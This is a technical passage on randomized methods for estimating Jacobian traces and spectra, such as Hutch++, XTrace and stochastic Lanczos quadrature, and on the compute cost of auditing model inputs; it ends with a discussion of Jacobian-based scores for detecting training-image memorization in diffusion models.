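Gaussian probes are easy to analyze, but they are never the most accurate of the three usual choices for estimating only a trace. With random signs, vᵢ² is always 1, so the diagonal of JJᵀ adds no noise. Li and colleagues show that the remaining noise comes entirely from overlap between the rows of J. It is zero if the rows are perpendicular and greatest if they are all parallel, which is another case where one direction dominates.

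Another choice of probe is a vector of fixed length √n that points in a uniformly random direction, where A is n × n. The estimate's error depends only on how far the eigenvalues of A are from their average. This suits transformer blocks that are close to the identity matrix, since their singular values are all close to 1. For the identity matrix, fixed-length and random-sign probes have no error, while one Gaussian probe at n = 4,096 has a standard error of 2.2%.

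Neither choice helps much with a strong outlier. Suppose J has 4,096 singular values, of which one is 30 and the others are 1. The squares add up to 4,095 + 900 = 4,995, and r is 30.6. Eight Gaussian probes give a standard error of 9%, and fixed-length probes do almost no better because most of the variation comes from the eigenvalue of 900. Random-sign probes can do better, but only if the outlying direction lies close to a coordinate axis. Compared with an ordinary input whose singular values are all 1, the largest singular value is 30 times as large, but the sum of squares is only 22% larger. That increase of 899 is only about twice the standard error of 451.

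### Removing the dominant directions first

Since the noise comes mainly from the largest singular values, one remedy is to compute their contribution exactly and use probes only for the rest. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2021), in *Hutch++*, turned this idea into an algorithm with strong guarantees. For a symmetric matrix A, the steps are:

1. Multiply A by t random vectors and build the matrix Q from the results, as in randomized singular value decomposition.
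2. Compute the trace of QᵀAQ, which is the exact contribution of the directions in Q.
3. Draw s new probes, subtract from each its components along the columns of Q, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what remains.
4. Add the two numbers.

The guarantee requires a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning a symmetric one with no negative eigenvalues, which JᵀJ always is. Suppose first that Q contained exactly the k leading eigenvectors of A. The next eigenvalue is at most tr(A)/k, because the k eigenvalues before it are at least as large and add up to at most tr(A). The squares of the remaining eigenvalues therefore add up to at most tr(A)²/k. With s Gaussian probes, the standard error for the remainder is at most √(2/(sk)) times the trace. To reach a relative error of e, s and k each need to be only about 1/e, whereas Hutchinson's estimator can need about 1/e² probes.

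In practice, Q only approximates the leading eigenvectors, but Meyer and colleagues show that a single multiplication by A makes the approximation good enough. Epperly and colleagues bound the relative root-mean-square error by 1/√(sk) when t = 2k + 1.

When A is JᵀJ, the first step takes two Jacobian products per vector, one forward and one backward. The later steps take only one forward product per vector, because they use only its squared length. The total is 3t + s Jacobian products. The table compares this with Hutchinson's estimator.

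| Relative error | Hutchinson, r = 50 | Hutchinson, r = 1 | Hutch++, guaranteed for any r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 products | 200 | 73 |
| 5% | 16 | 800 | 143 |
| 1% | 400 | 20,000 | 703 |

Plain probes are better when many directions contribute and a rough answer is enough. Hutch++ helps when there are strong outliers, often far more than its guarantee implies. For the Jacobian with one singular value of 30, Hutch++ with three vectors to build Q and one more probe takes ten Jacobian products, and its error is at most 2.6% by a more detailed bound. Ten plain Gaussian probes have a standard error of 8%.

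Meyer and colleagues also proved that no method based on matrix-vector products can improve on 1/e in the worst case by more than a logarithmic factor. An earlier lower bound of 1/e² applies to methods that use only the numbers vᵀAv. It does not apply to Hutch++, which uses the whole vector Av to build Q.

No such relative guarantee is possible for a matrix with eigenvalues of both signs, because its trace can be zero even if the matrix isn't. This affects any estimate of the trace of a Jacobian itself. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (2026), for example, uses random-sign probes to estimate this trace in a detector for memorized images.

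### Variants of Hutch++

Hutch++ users must choose how many products to use for Q, and Meyer and colleagues use a third of all products in each of the first three steps. Persson, Cortinovis and Kressner (2022), in *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation*, point out that this can be wasteful. If the singular values are nearly equal, building Q barely helps, and if they fall off quickly, the remaining probes are hardly needed. Their adaptive version enlarges Q one vector at a time and stops when another vector would no longer reduce the estimated total number of products. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with eigenvalues 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, a 5% error tolerance and a 1% chance of failure, the best size for Q was seven vectors.

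They also developed Nyström++, which replaces steps 1 and 2 of Hutch++ with the Nyström approximation from the previous section. It works only for positive semidefinite matrices, but the auditor can choose all the random vectors in advance. For the sensitivity matrix of a dataset, this means one pass over the inputs is enough, whereas Hutch++ needs a second pass once Q is known.

*XTrace* (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) uses every random vector both to build Q and to probe the remainder. It leaves out one vector, builds Q from the others, and uses the omitted vector as the probe. It repeats this for each vector and averages the results. One shared calculation produces every Q, which takes far fewer products than building each separately. With m products, XTrace uses m/2 random vectors and needs two rounds of multiplication. XNysTrace, a version for positive semidefinite matrices, uses m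 vectors and needs only one round. *Make the most of what you have* (2025), a thesis on such algorithms, extends the leave-one-out approach to other matrix properties.

The spread of the leave-one-out estimates also gives an estimate of the error. The leave-one-out estimates aren't independent, so the usual standard error formula isn't exact, but Epperly, Tropp and Webber find that it works well in practice.

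Epperly and colleagues compared the methods on 4,096 × 4,096 matrices from quantum physics. When the eigenvalues fell off slowly, all methods were about equally accurate, and even plain probes gave three correct digits. When the eigenvalues fell off quickly, XNysTrace was the most accurate, followed by XTrace, Nyström++ and Hutch++, with the plain estimator far behind.

Resphering, a further refinement, suits a spectrum with a few outliers and many nearly equal values. It subtracts the components along Q from the probes for the remainder, then rescales those probes to a fixed length. In the example with one singular value of 30, if Q contained the outlying direction exactly, the remaining eigenvalues would all be 1 and the estimate would have no error. In one published example, resphering made Hutch++ about ten times more accurate.

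### Stochastic Lanczos quadrature

Very different spectra can have the same trace. Stochastic Lanczos quadrature instead estimates the full spectral density. A random unit vector v is equally likely to point in any direction, so its squared component along each eigenvector uᵢ of an n × n symmetric matrix A averages 1/n. If we give each eigenvalue a weight equal to this squared component, the resulting distribution is on average the spectral density.

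Computing that distribution exactly would require all the eigenvectors. The Lanczos method replaces it with a few points:

1. Draw a random vector v of length 1.
2. Run k steps of the Lanczos method on A = JᵀJ, starting from v, to get the small tridiagonal matrix T.
3. Compute the eigenvalues of T, which are the nodes, and its eigenvectors scaled to length 1. The weight of each node is the square of the first entry of its eigenvector.
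4. Repeat with other random vectors if necessary and average the resulting distributions.

In the earlier Lanczos example, JᵀJ has eigenvalues 9, 4 and 1, so the true density has a third of its mass at each. Two steps from a vector with three equal entries give nodes at 8.49 and 1.82, with weights 0.43 and 0.57. This two-node distribution has the same mean, mean square and mean cube as the true density. In general, k nodes reproduce the weighted averages of all powers of the eigenvalues up to 2k − 1.

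The nodes and weights also give estimates of other spectral summaries, such as effective rank. The logarithm of the effective rank based on squared singular values is log S − (Σ λ log λ)/S, where the λ are the eigenvalues of JᵀJ and S is their sum. Multiplying the weighted averages of λ and λ log λ by n estimates S and Σ λ log λ. But each probe's estimate of S is the same as its Hutchinson estimate, so a dominant direction makes it just as noisy.

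Physicists often use the kernel polynomial method, which estimates averages of Chebyshev polynomials of A and builds a smooth curve from them. It requires an interval known to contain all the eigenvalues, which is awkward in an audit because a few inputs may have eigenvalues far outside the usual range. The Lanczos method adapts to the spectrum and needs no such interval. Some researchers have avoided it because of rounding errors, but Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2022), in *Randomized matrix-free quadrature for spectrum and spectral sum approximation*, argue that it usually performs better than methods that compute the polynomials explicitly, even without reorthogonalization. They recommend using it to implement the kernel polynomial method too.

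### The accuracy of an estimated density

The usual measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that mass has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If both distributions consist of n equally weighted values, it is the average distance between corresponding values after sorting both lists. For the three-eigenvalue example, the distance between the true density and the two-node estimate is 1.39, or 17% of the range from 1 to 9.

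Reaching an error of e times the width of the spectrum takes only about 1/e products with A in total, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as long as e is at least 1/√n. For smaller e, noise from the random weights dominates the error, and the number of probes must grow in proportion to 1/(ne²).

Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru (2021) show in *Analysis of stochastic Lanczos quadrature for spectrum approximation* that, for n = 4,096, 121 Lanczos steps from each of two random vectors guarantee an error of at most 10% of the spectrum's width with 99% probability. This takes 242 products with JᵀJ, or 484 Jacobian products. For an error of 1/64, or 1/√n, the bounds require 769 steps from each of 55 vectors. In total, that is about ten times the 4,096 steps that would recover the whole spectrum in exact arithmetic, so the guarantee has no practical use at that accuracy. The method is usually much more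 accurate than its bounds guarantee. According to Epperly and colleagues, one random vector is usually enough for one or two correct digits in Wasserstein distance.

An outlier weakens the guarantee for all the other eigenvalues. In the example with one singular value of 30, the eigenvalues of JᵀJ range from 1 to 900, and 1/64 of that range is about 14. An estimate could therefore place the 4,095 ordinary eigenvalues at 10 instead of 1 and still meet the guarantee.

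Bhattacharjee, Jayaram and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Spectral Density Estimation via Explicit and Implicit Deflation*, fix this by finding the largest eigenvalues first and estimating the density of the rest separately. Removing l eigenvalues takes roughly l log n extra products and makes the error proportional to the next largest eigenvalue instead of the largest. In the example, removing one eigenvalue reduces the scale of the error from 900 to 1. They also show that stochastic Lanczos quadrature achieves much of this improvement because it finds the outlying eigenvalues itself.

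### What a density can miss

At n = 4,096, each singular direction holds 1/4,096 of the mass in the density. The guarantee of about 1/e products holds only down to an error of 1/√n, or 1/64, which is 64 times that mass. If an estimated density moved the eigenvalue of 900 to 1 and got everything else right, its error would be 1/4,096 of the width. The estimate would count as very accurate but miss the one direction that an auditor wants to find. Even 64 such directions could disappear without the error exceeding 1/64.

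Requiring more accuracy is unrealistic, because the formula of Chen, Trogdon and Ubaru calls for about 223,000 random vectors to guarantee an error below 1/4,096. The problem also grows with the size of the matrix. The Jacobian for a whole text of 1,000 tokens has about 4.1 million directions, and the guaranteed error bound of about 1/2,000 is roughly 2,000 times the share of a single direction.

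The density is better suited to detecting changes that involve many directions. For any chosen cutoff, a single random vector gives the fraction of eigenvalues below it to within 5 percentage points, or about 205 of the 4,096 directions, with a probability above 99.99%. This doesn't include the error from using a limited number of Lanczos steps. An auditor could therefore detect an input at which a quarter of the singular values had collapsed, but not one at which a single singular value had grown.

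The Lanczos nodes may still include the extreme value, because Lanczos converges quickly to well-separated eigenvalues at the ends of the spectrum. In the example, JᵀJ has only two distinct eigenvalues, so in exact arithmetic two steps produce nodes at 900 and 1. A real model's spectrum takes more steps. The largest node then estimates the largest eigenvalue from below and may miss it, as in any Lanczos run from a random start.

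The weight of the extreme node is much less reliable than its position. It equals the squared component of a random vector along one direction, which averages 1/4,096 but varies widely. The weight is less than a tenth of the correct value in about a quarter of runs, and more than four times the correct value in about 5%. An auditor who multiplied it by 4,096 to count the outlying directions could get 0 or 4 instead of 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore set the weight to 1/n for every node that has converged to an eigenvalue. An auditor can check convergence from the residual.

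Later processing can easily lose the extreme node. In a histogram, its bar has a height of about 1/4,096, and smoothing can remove it. If an outlier occurs at only one of 10,000 inputs, averaging their densities reduces its share to about one part in 41 million. An auditor who wants both kinds of information should record the largest node for each input before binning or averaging the densities.

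## What it costs to cover a dataset

Passes through the model account for most of the computation in a spectral audit. Most auditors of a large model can't compute exact Jacobians for a million inputs, but eight random probes per input take only about nine times as much computation as running the model on the dataset once. Whether eight are enough depends on whether the goal is a dataset average or a score for each input, because the two require different splits of the same computation between inputs and probes per input.

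### A budget for a million prompts

If the auditor sums over target positions and averages over source positions, each prompt has one d × d Jacobian from a given layer to the last. To compute it exactly, the auditor finds one row at a time. For row i, the auditor starts a backward pass with a 1 at coordinate i of the final residual stream at every target position. The pass yields row i for every earlier layer, so covering 80 layers takes no more passes than covering the first one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) puts the total at one forward pass and d backward passes per prompt. Software usually runs several rows as a batch, which saves time without reducing the amount of arithmetic.

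For d = 8,192 and a million prompts, that makes 8.2 billion backward passes. Eight random probes per prompt take 8 million.

To convert passes into hours, suppose the model has 70 billion parameters, each prompt has 128 tokens, and a GPU sustains 400 trillion operations per second, roughly 40% of an Nvidia H100's peak. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 18 trillion in total. A backward pass takes about the same number if it skips the gradients for the weights. A million passes of either kind then take 12.4 GPU-hours.

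| Computation for each prompt | Products per prompt | Products for a million prompts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random probes | 8 | 8 million | 100 |
| Largest singular value, 34 Lanczos steps | 68 | 68 million | 850 |
| Top 20 singular values, randomized decomposition with two power iterations | 180 | 180 million | 2,200 |
| Exact Jacobian | 8,192 | 8.2 billion | 102,000 |

The 34 steps come from Tropp's bound for an average error of 1% in the largest squared singular value. The first and last rows of the table cover every layer, but each of the middle two covers only one. Each Lanczos step multiplies by both J and Jᵀ, and the resulting vector differs from layer to layer, so each layer needs its own run. Running Lanczos from all 80 layers would take about 34,000 GPU-hours, even with shorter runs from later layers.

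Eight probes estimate the sum of squared singular values with a standard error of about 0.6% if all the singular values are equal and 50% if one dominates. They don't reliably measure the largest singular value or how fast the others fall off. The same 8 million passes could instead compute an exact mean Jacobian over about 1,000 prompts, which would describe the model's average response but give no score for the other 999,000 prompts.

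### Many inputs or many probes

Suppose the auditor wants the average of some score over a dataset and uses m probes on each of N randomly chosen inputs. Let B be the variance of the true score between inputs and W the variance that a single probe adds. Each input's estimate has variance B + W/m, so the average over N independent inputs has variance

B/N + W/(Nm).

If a forward pass costs f and a backward pass costs b, the total cost is C = N(f + bm), because one forward pass serves all the probes on an input. Substituting N = C/(f + bm) turns the variance into

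(fB + bW + bBm + fW/m)/C.

Only the last two terms depend on m. Their sum is smallest when bB = fW/m², which gives

m = √(Wf/(Bb)).

The best m doesn't depend on the budget C, so a larger budget should go entirely into more inputs. For example, suppose the score is the sum of squared singular values divided by its average, and its standard deviation between inputs is 0.25, so B is 0.0625. In the worst case, one direction dominates each Jacobian and W is about 2. If a backward pass takes 1.3 times as long as a forward pass, the best m is then about 5. If 50 directions contribute equally instead, W is 0.04 and the formula gives 0.7, so the auditor should use one probe per input.

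The next table shows the worst case with a budget equal to 750,000 forward passes.

| Probes per input | Inputs covered | Standard error of the dataset average | Standard error of one input's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 326,000 | 0.25% | 141% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.22% | 63% |
| 100 | 5,725 | 0.38% | 14% |

The dataset average is almost equally accurate with one probe per input or five, but an auditor who wants to flag individual inputs has to run the extra probes on each one. A pilot run with at least two probes per input can estimate B and W. The variance among probes on the same input estimates W. The variance of the inputs' mean scores, minus W/m, estimates B, where m is the number of probes per input.

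The formula also works for an average matrix if B and W are the variances summed over all entries. For the sensitivity matrix, a single probe's squared error is r + 1 times the squared Frobenius norm of JᵀJ, where r is the participation ratio, roughly the number of directions that contribute. So a few probes per input are enough when a few directions dominate.

*Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to compress robot-control models to 4-bit precision. This required estimating how rounding errors inside each layer would change the robot's final action. The action has 448 coordinates, so an exact calculation would take 448 backward passes per input. Using 12 random probes on each of 10,919 inputs took about 131,000 passes instead of 4.9 million. The resulting matrices predicted the damage from compressing each of 300 layers separately, with a correlation of 0.95. Noisy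 traces were sufficient because they were only used to rank parts of the model whose traces differed by factors of ten to 10,000.

Saini and colleagues used even less compute for their image encoder. They took four crops from each of 100 photographs and ran eight probes per crop, for a total of 3,200 backward passes. When they repeated the fit with new crops and probes, the two sets of 64 leading directions had an overlap of 0.962.

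Random probes are less useful for estimating the mean Jacobian, because using them to spread the passes over more prompts doesn't make the full matrix more accurate. If c is a Gaussian probe, c(Jᵀc)ᵀ is an unbiased estimate of J, but its squared error is d + 1 times the squared Frobenius norm of J. With K passes in total, the squared probe error is therefore about d/K times the average squared norm. Averaging exact Jacobians over K/d prompts takes the same number of passes, and the squared error is d/K times the variance between inputs, which can't exceed the average squared norm.

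Several projects use random probes for this purpose anyway. *From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) uses eight on each of 100 prompts. The open-source project jspace published mean Jacobians for Llama 3.1 8B, estimated from 32 random projections on each of 1,000 prompts. An exact fit takes 4,096 passes per prompt. If each projection uses one random vector for the whole prompt, the probe error is √(4,097/32,000), or 36% of a typical Jacobian's Frobenius norm. Fitting eight prompts exactly would take about as many passes, and the expected error would be no larger.

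The noise affects the strongest directions much less because it spreads over all d output directions. If every prompt had the same Jacobian with a stable rank of 10, the relative error in its response along the top singular direction would be √(11/32,000), or about 2%. Such a fit can therefore be useful for reading the leading directions even if most of the matrix's entries are noisy.

### Measured fitting costs and convergence

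GPT-2 medium has 355 million parameters and a width of 1,024. On one Nvidia L4, a modest data-center GPU, an exact fit takes 22 to 24 seconds per 128-token prompt, with eight rows in each backward batch. At that rate, 100 prompts take about 40 minutes, 1,000 take more than six hours, and a million would take about nine months, even for this small model. Eight probes per prompt fit in one backward batch, which takes about 0.18 seconds, so a million prompts would take about two days of backward passes.

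The time depends on the earliest layer the auditor wants, since the backward pass to that layer also computes the gradients for later layers. Each backward batch takes about 5 milliseconds, plus 9 milliseconds for every layer it crosses. Stopping at layer 12 of 24 instead of layer 4 cuts the time by 39%.

Early layers also need more data. The error of the mean Jacobian falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts, but it is about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same accuracy. An auditor can estimate this error without knowing the true mean by computing the mean Jacobian separately on two halves of the data. The two means differ only because of noise, and the error of the combined mean is typically half the size of that difference.

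Small changes in the running mean are a weaker check. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) fits mean Jacobians to 1,000 prompts and reports final relative shifts of at most 0.016 in one model and about 0.005 in another. A shift can be small because each new prompt has little weight. After n prompts, the standard error of the mean is about √n times the shift caused by a single prompt, or about 32 times for n = 1,000.

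Coarse patterns stabilize with fewer prompts than individual entries do. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) fitted lenses to 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text, and compared the geometry of different layers. One prompt was enough to distinguish early layers from late ones, and the pattern from 100 prompts closely resembled the one from 1,000. The comparison summarizes whole layers, so it doesn't show that 100 prompts are enough to estimate a particular singular vector.

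The mean Jacobian of GPT-2 medium is also hard to compress. Capturing 90% of its spectral variance takes between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. The full matrix has d² entries, where d is 1,024, while k singular values and both sets of singular vectors take about 2kd numbers, so compression saves space only if k is below 512. A single prompt's Jacobian may have a steeper spectrum, since averaging can flatten the spectrum.

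*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reading intermediate activations without fitting a mean Jacobian. The method passes an activation through the model's remaining layers, with limited attention to other positions. In SmolLM3-3B, fitting a mean Jacobian to 100 prompts took 18 times as long as calibrating this method and using it to read 64 test sequences. In OLMo3-7B, it took 44 times as long.

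The comparison reverses for large datasets, because applying a fitted matrix takes very little compute. For P fitting prompts and a model with L layers and width d, Gu and colleagues put the break-even point at about Pd/(L + 1) sequences read at every layer. With 100 prompts, that is about 5,500 sequences for SmolLM3-3B (width 2,048, 36 layers) and 12,400 for OLMo3-7B (width 4,096, 32 layers). For a million sequences, the mean Jacobian takes far less compute, although it uses the same directions to read every context.

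### Memory, attention code and precision

A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. For a 1,000-token text in an 80-layer model of width 8,192, the residual stream alone takes 1.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and the activations inside the layers take several times as much. Akbari and colleagues keep these activations in memory until all 12 probes are finished, so they run the model forward only once per input.

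Many training programs save memory with activation checkpointing, which discards activations and recomputes them during the backward pass. This can prevent forward-mode differentiation from running. In *Is Your Uncertainty Map Wrong, or Is Its Target?*, Ribas and Oliveras Tous (2026) studied Jacobians of image-denoising networks. PyTorch's forward-mode function failed with an error in all three public codebases they tried, until they turned checkpointing off. On full-size brain scans, a single Jacobian-vector product then ran out of memory on a 40-gigabyte GPU. On smaller inputs, each product took about 4 times as long as a forward pass in one network and 6.5 times in another. At 4 times, the 34 Lanczos steps in the budget would take as long as about 170 passes per prompt instead of 68.

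Much of the difficulty in computing forward-mode derivatives of transformers comes from attention. For T tokens, ordinary attention builds a T × T table of scores. FlashAttention, the usual fast implementation, computes the table in small tiles and never stores all of it, but its standard version doesn't support forward-mode derivatives. *Channel Match* (2026) compares two alternatives that do, using 15,000 tokens in a model that generates 3D shapes. A plain implementation took 454 milliseconds and 67.6 gigabytes, while a custom tiled one took 42 milliseconds and about 0.2 gigabytes. FlashAttention without derivatives took 4.8 milliseconds, so even the custom version was almost nine times slower. *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) reports a typical slowdown of about three times. *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) saves some work by reusing results that FlashAttention has already stored.

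Backward passes can replace forward mode. Since Jᵀu is linear in u, differentiating vᵀJᵀu with respect to u gives Jv. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) uses this trick, but had to run plain attention in 32-bit precision because the fast versions lack second derivatives. *FlashBoB* (2026) provides a fast second derivative for attention. At 32,768 tokens, its attention takes about 7 gigabytes of memory, but a complete second-order training step for GPT-2 Small takes about 135 gigabytes, mostly for activations outside attention.

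Ordinary backward passes are enough for an auditor who wants only the sum of squared singular values. The Lanczos method and power iteration need products with both the Jacobian and its transpose, but they are still practical on modest hardware. Gu and colleagues ran 30 steps of a related matrix-free method on 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, using one consumer graphics card at a time.

Higher numerical precision takes more compute and memory. Ostrow and colleagues computed their exact Jacobians in 32-bit precision with plain attention, on texts cut to 57 tokens. Even so, they kept only the 100 largest singular values of each Jacobian because the rest might be noise. The custom code in *Channel Match* reads 16-bit inputs but adds up the results in 32 bits, which limits rounding error without doubling the memory for the inputs.

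*Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention* (2026) shows how to measure the remaining error in attention. It records the 16-bit inputs to an attention layer during a real run, recomputes the vector-Jacobian product from the same inputs in 64-bit arithmetic, and compares the result with the original. An auditor could do this for a sample of inputs before trusting small differences between scores.

### What to store for each input

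Exact 16-bit Jacobians for 80 layers of width 8,192 would take 10.7 gigabytes per prompt, or 10.7 petabytes for a million prompts. The squared lengths from eight probes at all 80 layers take 2.6 kilobytes per prompt, or 2.6 gigabytes for a million. Storing all eight values rather than just their average is worth the space, because their spread gives an error estimate for each input.

To see which directions the model responds to, the auditor can store the vectors Jᵀv themselves at one or two chosen layers, since their squared lengths don't show direction. Eight such vectors take 131 kilobytes per prompt and layer, so a million prompts take 131 gigabytes per layer. The probes don't need to be stored because the auditor can recreate them from the random seed.

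Averaging over a dataset requires storing only one running total per layer. At width 8,192, a 32-bit total takes 268 megabytes, or 21 gigabytes for 80 layers. The auditor should draw fresh probes for each input. If all inputs share the same probes and have similar Jacobians, the probe noise in the average stays close to W/m instead of falling to W/(Nm).

A programming detail can also make the totals wrong. When several layers read the same activations, as the query, key and value calculations in attention do, the gradient at those activations is the sum of the layers' contributions. Akbari and colleagues initially attributed this whole sum to each layer, so they had to give each layer its own copy of its input and recompute their matrices.

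### Screening in stages

An auditor who wants to find unusual inputs can compute a cheap score for all of them and a detailed spectrum for the few that stand out. With a million prompts and d = 8,192, one plan would be:

1. Use eight probes on every prompt, for 8 million passes.
2. Run 50 Lanczos steps on the 10,000 prompts with the most extreme scores, for 1 million products.
3. Compute exact Jacobians for the 100 most unusual of these, for 0.8 million passes.

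The total is 9.8 million, about 0.1% of the cost of exact Jacobians for every prompt.

A fitted mean Jacobian could further reduce the computation needed for the first stage. *Silent Alarm* (2026) reads prompts through a Jacobian lens with one forward pass each and no text generation. On GPT-2 medium, comparing activations with 1,000 precomputed word directions at five layers adds less than 2% to the arithmetic of a forward pass. However, the resulting score describes the activations and gives no information about how the prompt's own Jacobian differs from the mean.

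Ribas and Oliveras Tous used the diagonal of a network's Jacobian to predict which pixels of an image the network would restore badly, and measured how much worse the predictions were when they only estimated the diagonal. For one network, tested on its own samples, the rank correlation with the actual errors was 0.298 with 5 probes, 0.435 with 200 and 0.448 with the exact diagonal. These took about 20, 800 and 49,000 forward passes. Five probes therefore gave two-thirds of the exact diagonal's correlation with about 0.04% of the forward passes.

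More computation doesn't help if the exact score is a poor guide to errors. In 4 of the 14 combinations of network and image set, the exact diagonal was weakly negatively correlated with the errors (down to −0.13), and so were accurate estimates of it. An auditor should therefore compute the exact score on a small labeled sample before estimating it for a million inputs.

The first score also limits what later stages can find. In the earlier example, one singular value of 30 among 4,095 equal to 1 raised the Jacobian's sum of squares by 22%. Suppose that this sum varies by 20% (one standard deviation) across ordinary inputs, and that the auditor sends the top 1% of inputs to the next stage. With eight probes, the outlier would be sent on only about 14% of the time. More probes wouldn't help, because the main obstacle is the ordinary variation between inputs. Four Lanczos steps also take eight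 products and would find the value of 30. However, they would cover only one layer and require software that can compute both kinds of product.

Later stages clear inputs that looked unusual only because of probe noise, but the auditor needs a different kind of evidence to clear harmless inputs whose spectra really are unusual.

To estimate how much the first stage misses, the auditor can also run the detailed analysis on a random sample of unflagged inputs. If a sample of 1,000 contains no anomalies, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged inputs are anomalous. In a dataset of a million inputs, the first stage could still have missed almost 3,000 anomalies.

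## What scores from a single input's Jacobian can detect

The clearest evidence that a single input's Jacobian can reveal an unusual computation comes from image generators that copy their training images. Theory predicts how the Jacobian changes when such a model copies, and results from experiments on small models largely match. There is much less evidence for language models, because most published detectors use activations or gradients instead of the Jacobian's singular values.

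### How copying changes the spectrum

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image x. Here J is the Jacobian of the predicted noise with respect to x. Diffusion models sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which can expose private data or infringe copyright.

The noisy image is x = αs + bε, where s is the clean image, ε is the noise, and α and b set the proportions. Once a model has matched x to one stored image s, it predicts that the noise is (x − αs)/b. Since s stays fixed as x changes slightly, the Jacobian J is the identity matrix divided by b. All its singular values equal 1/b, and its stable rank equals the number of pixels.

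While the model is generating a new image, some features are not yet determined, so a change in x can alter the model's estimate of the clean image, and its noise estimate then changes less. For an ideal noise predictor, the eigenvalue of J in a given direction is (1 − α²v/b²)/b, where v is the variance of the clean image that remains in that direction. Near the end of generation, J should therefore have a flat spectrum for a copied image and an uneven one for a new image. An auditor who looked only for unusually large singular values would miss the flat spectrum.

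According to the theory in *Losing dimensions* (2024), a model can lose the ability to vary its output in some directions before others, and the directions in which the training data vary most are the most vulnerable. A model could therefore also copy only a prominent feature of a training image and still vary the rest.

Jaziri and colleagues, in *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories*, tracked the spectrum throughout generation. They trained a small model on 4,096 celebrity photographs from CelebA, reduced to 32 × 32 grayscale pixels. With 1,024 inputs and outputs, the Jacobian was small enough to compute exactly. They counted a generated image as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

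At the start, all the singular values are close to 1. At intermediate noise levels, the largest becomes much larger than the rest, and the stable rank drops sharply. This happens for both new and memorized images, but for memorized ones the gap opens earlier and is wider. The other singular values for memorized images then approach the largest, and the stable rank recovers much further than it does for new images. This would mean, by the formula for an ideal predictor, that the model's prediction becomes certain along one direction first and then along nearly all of them.

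The gap between the two largest singular values widens fastest at about the step where copying becomes hard to prevent. To test this, the researchers optimized small changes to the remaining steps of 5,000 memorized trajectories. Changes of one fixed size steered 96% of the trajectories away from a copy when they began ten steps before the gap widened fastest, 54% when they began at that step, and 7% when they began ten steps after it. Random changes of the same size almost never worked.

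The dominant direction also affects whether the model copies. Reversing the part of each late update along the leading right singular vector reduced one model's copying rate from 51.6% to 7.6%. Turning the update by the same angle in a random direction left the rate at 50.8%. The median turn was only about 4 degrees in both cases. Penalizing the largest singular value of an eight-row sketch of the Jacobian during training reduced copying from 8.8% to 1.6%, but made each training step almost four times slower.

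### The Jacobian Effective Rank score

Full spectra at nine points along a trajectory take about 40 seconds per image, even for this small model. Jaziri and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper score, Jacobian Effective Rank (JER). It is based on yet another version of effective rank,

(σ₁ + σ₂ + …)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

which always lies between the stable rank and the entropy-based effective rank of the plain singular values. Random probes can estimate the sum of squares easily, but not the plain sum. If a matrix is symmetric and its eigenvalues all have the same sign, though, the plain sum equals the absolute value of the trace. The noise predictor's Jacobian is close to such a matrix near the end of generation, so the score uses the trace instead:

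JER = (tr J)² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …).

If the trace has the wrong sign, the score is zero.

For a perfect copy with 1,024 pixels, the trace is 1,024/b and the sum of squares is 1,024/b², so JER is 1,024. If 24 directions were still free, with singular values of 0, JER would be 1,000, so the score counts the directions that the model has settled.

For a matrix that is not symmetric, JER can be too low. The earlier example J = [[3, 0], [4, 5]] has a trace of 8 and a sum of squares of 50, so JER is 64/50 = 1.28, while the formula with singular values gives 1.6. On 128 states for which the researchers could compute both versions, the two gave almost the same ranking of the images, with rank correlations of 0.994 and 0.978 for the two kinds of generator.

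One vector-Jacobian product gives both parts of the score. The auditor draws a probe z with random entries of +1 and −1 and computes q = Jᵀz. Hutchinson's estimate of J's trace is zᵀq, and the squared length of q estimates the sum of J's squared entries. The detector runs once, on a slightly noisy version of the finished image, with one or two probes. One or two can be enough because the Jacobian of a copied image is close to a multiple of the identity matrix, for which these probes give exact estimates.

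One kind of generator tested used DDIM, a standard way to run a diffusion model without adding fresh noise between steps. The other was a rectified-flow model, which predicts the velocity v that carries noise toward an image along a nearly straight path. The path adds a multiple of the identity matrix to the velocity's Jacobian, whether or not the model is copying. JER removes this term by using s ∂v/∂x − I, where s is the time along the path, from 0 to 1.

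Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to a Jacobian can greatly change the shape of its spectrum. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has a stable rank of 1, but adding 10 to both diagonal entries raises it to 1.83. In transformers, the Jacobian blocks that link a position to itself contain an identity matrix, so an auditor who scores language-model inputs by stable rank should check whether subtracting it changes the results.

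### Results on held-out images

Jaziri and colleagues chose thresholds on 1,000 generated images and tested the detectors on another 1,000. They compared JER with four baselines, including the full-spectrum method, which scores how strongly two rank measures recover after they collapse.

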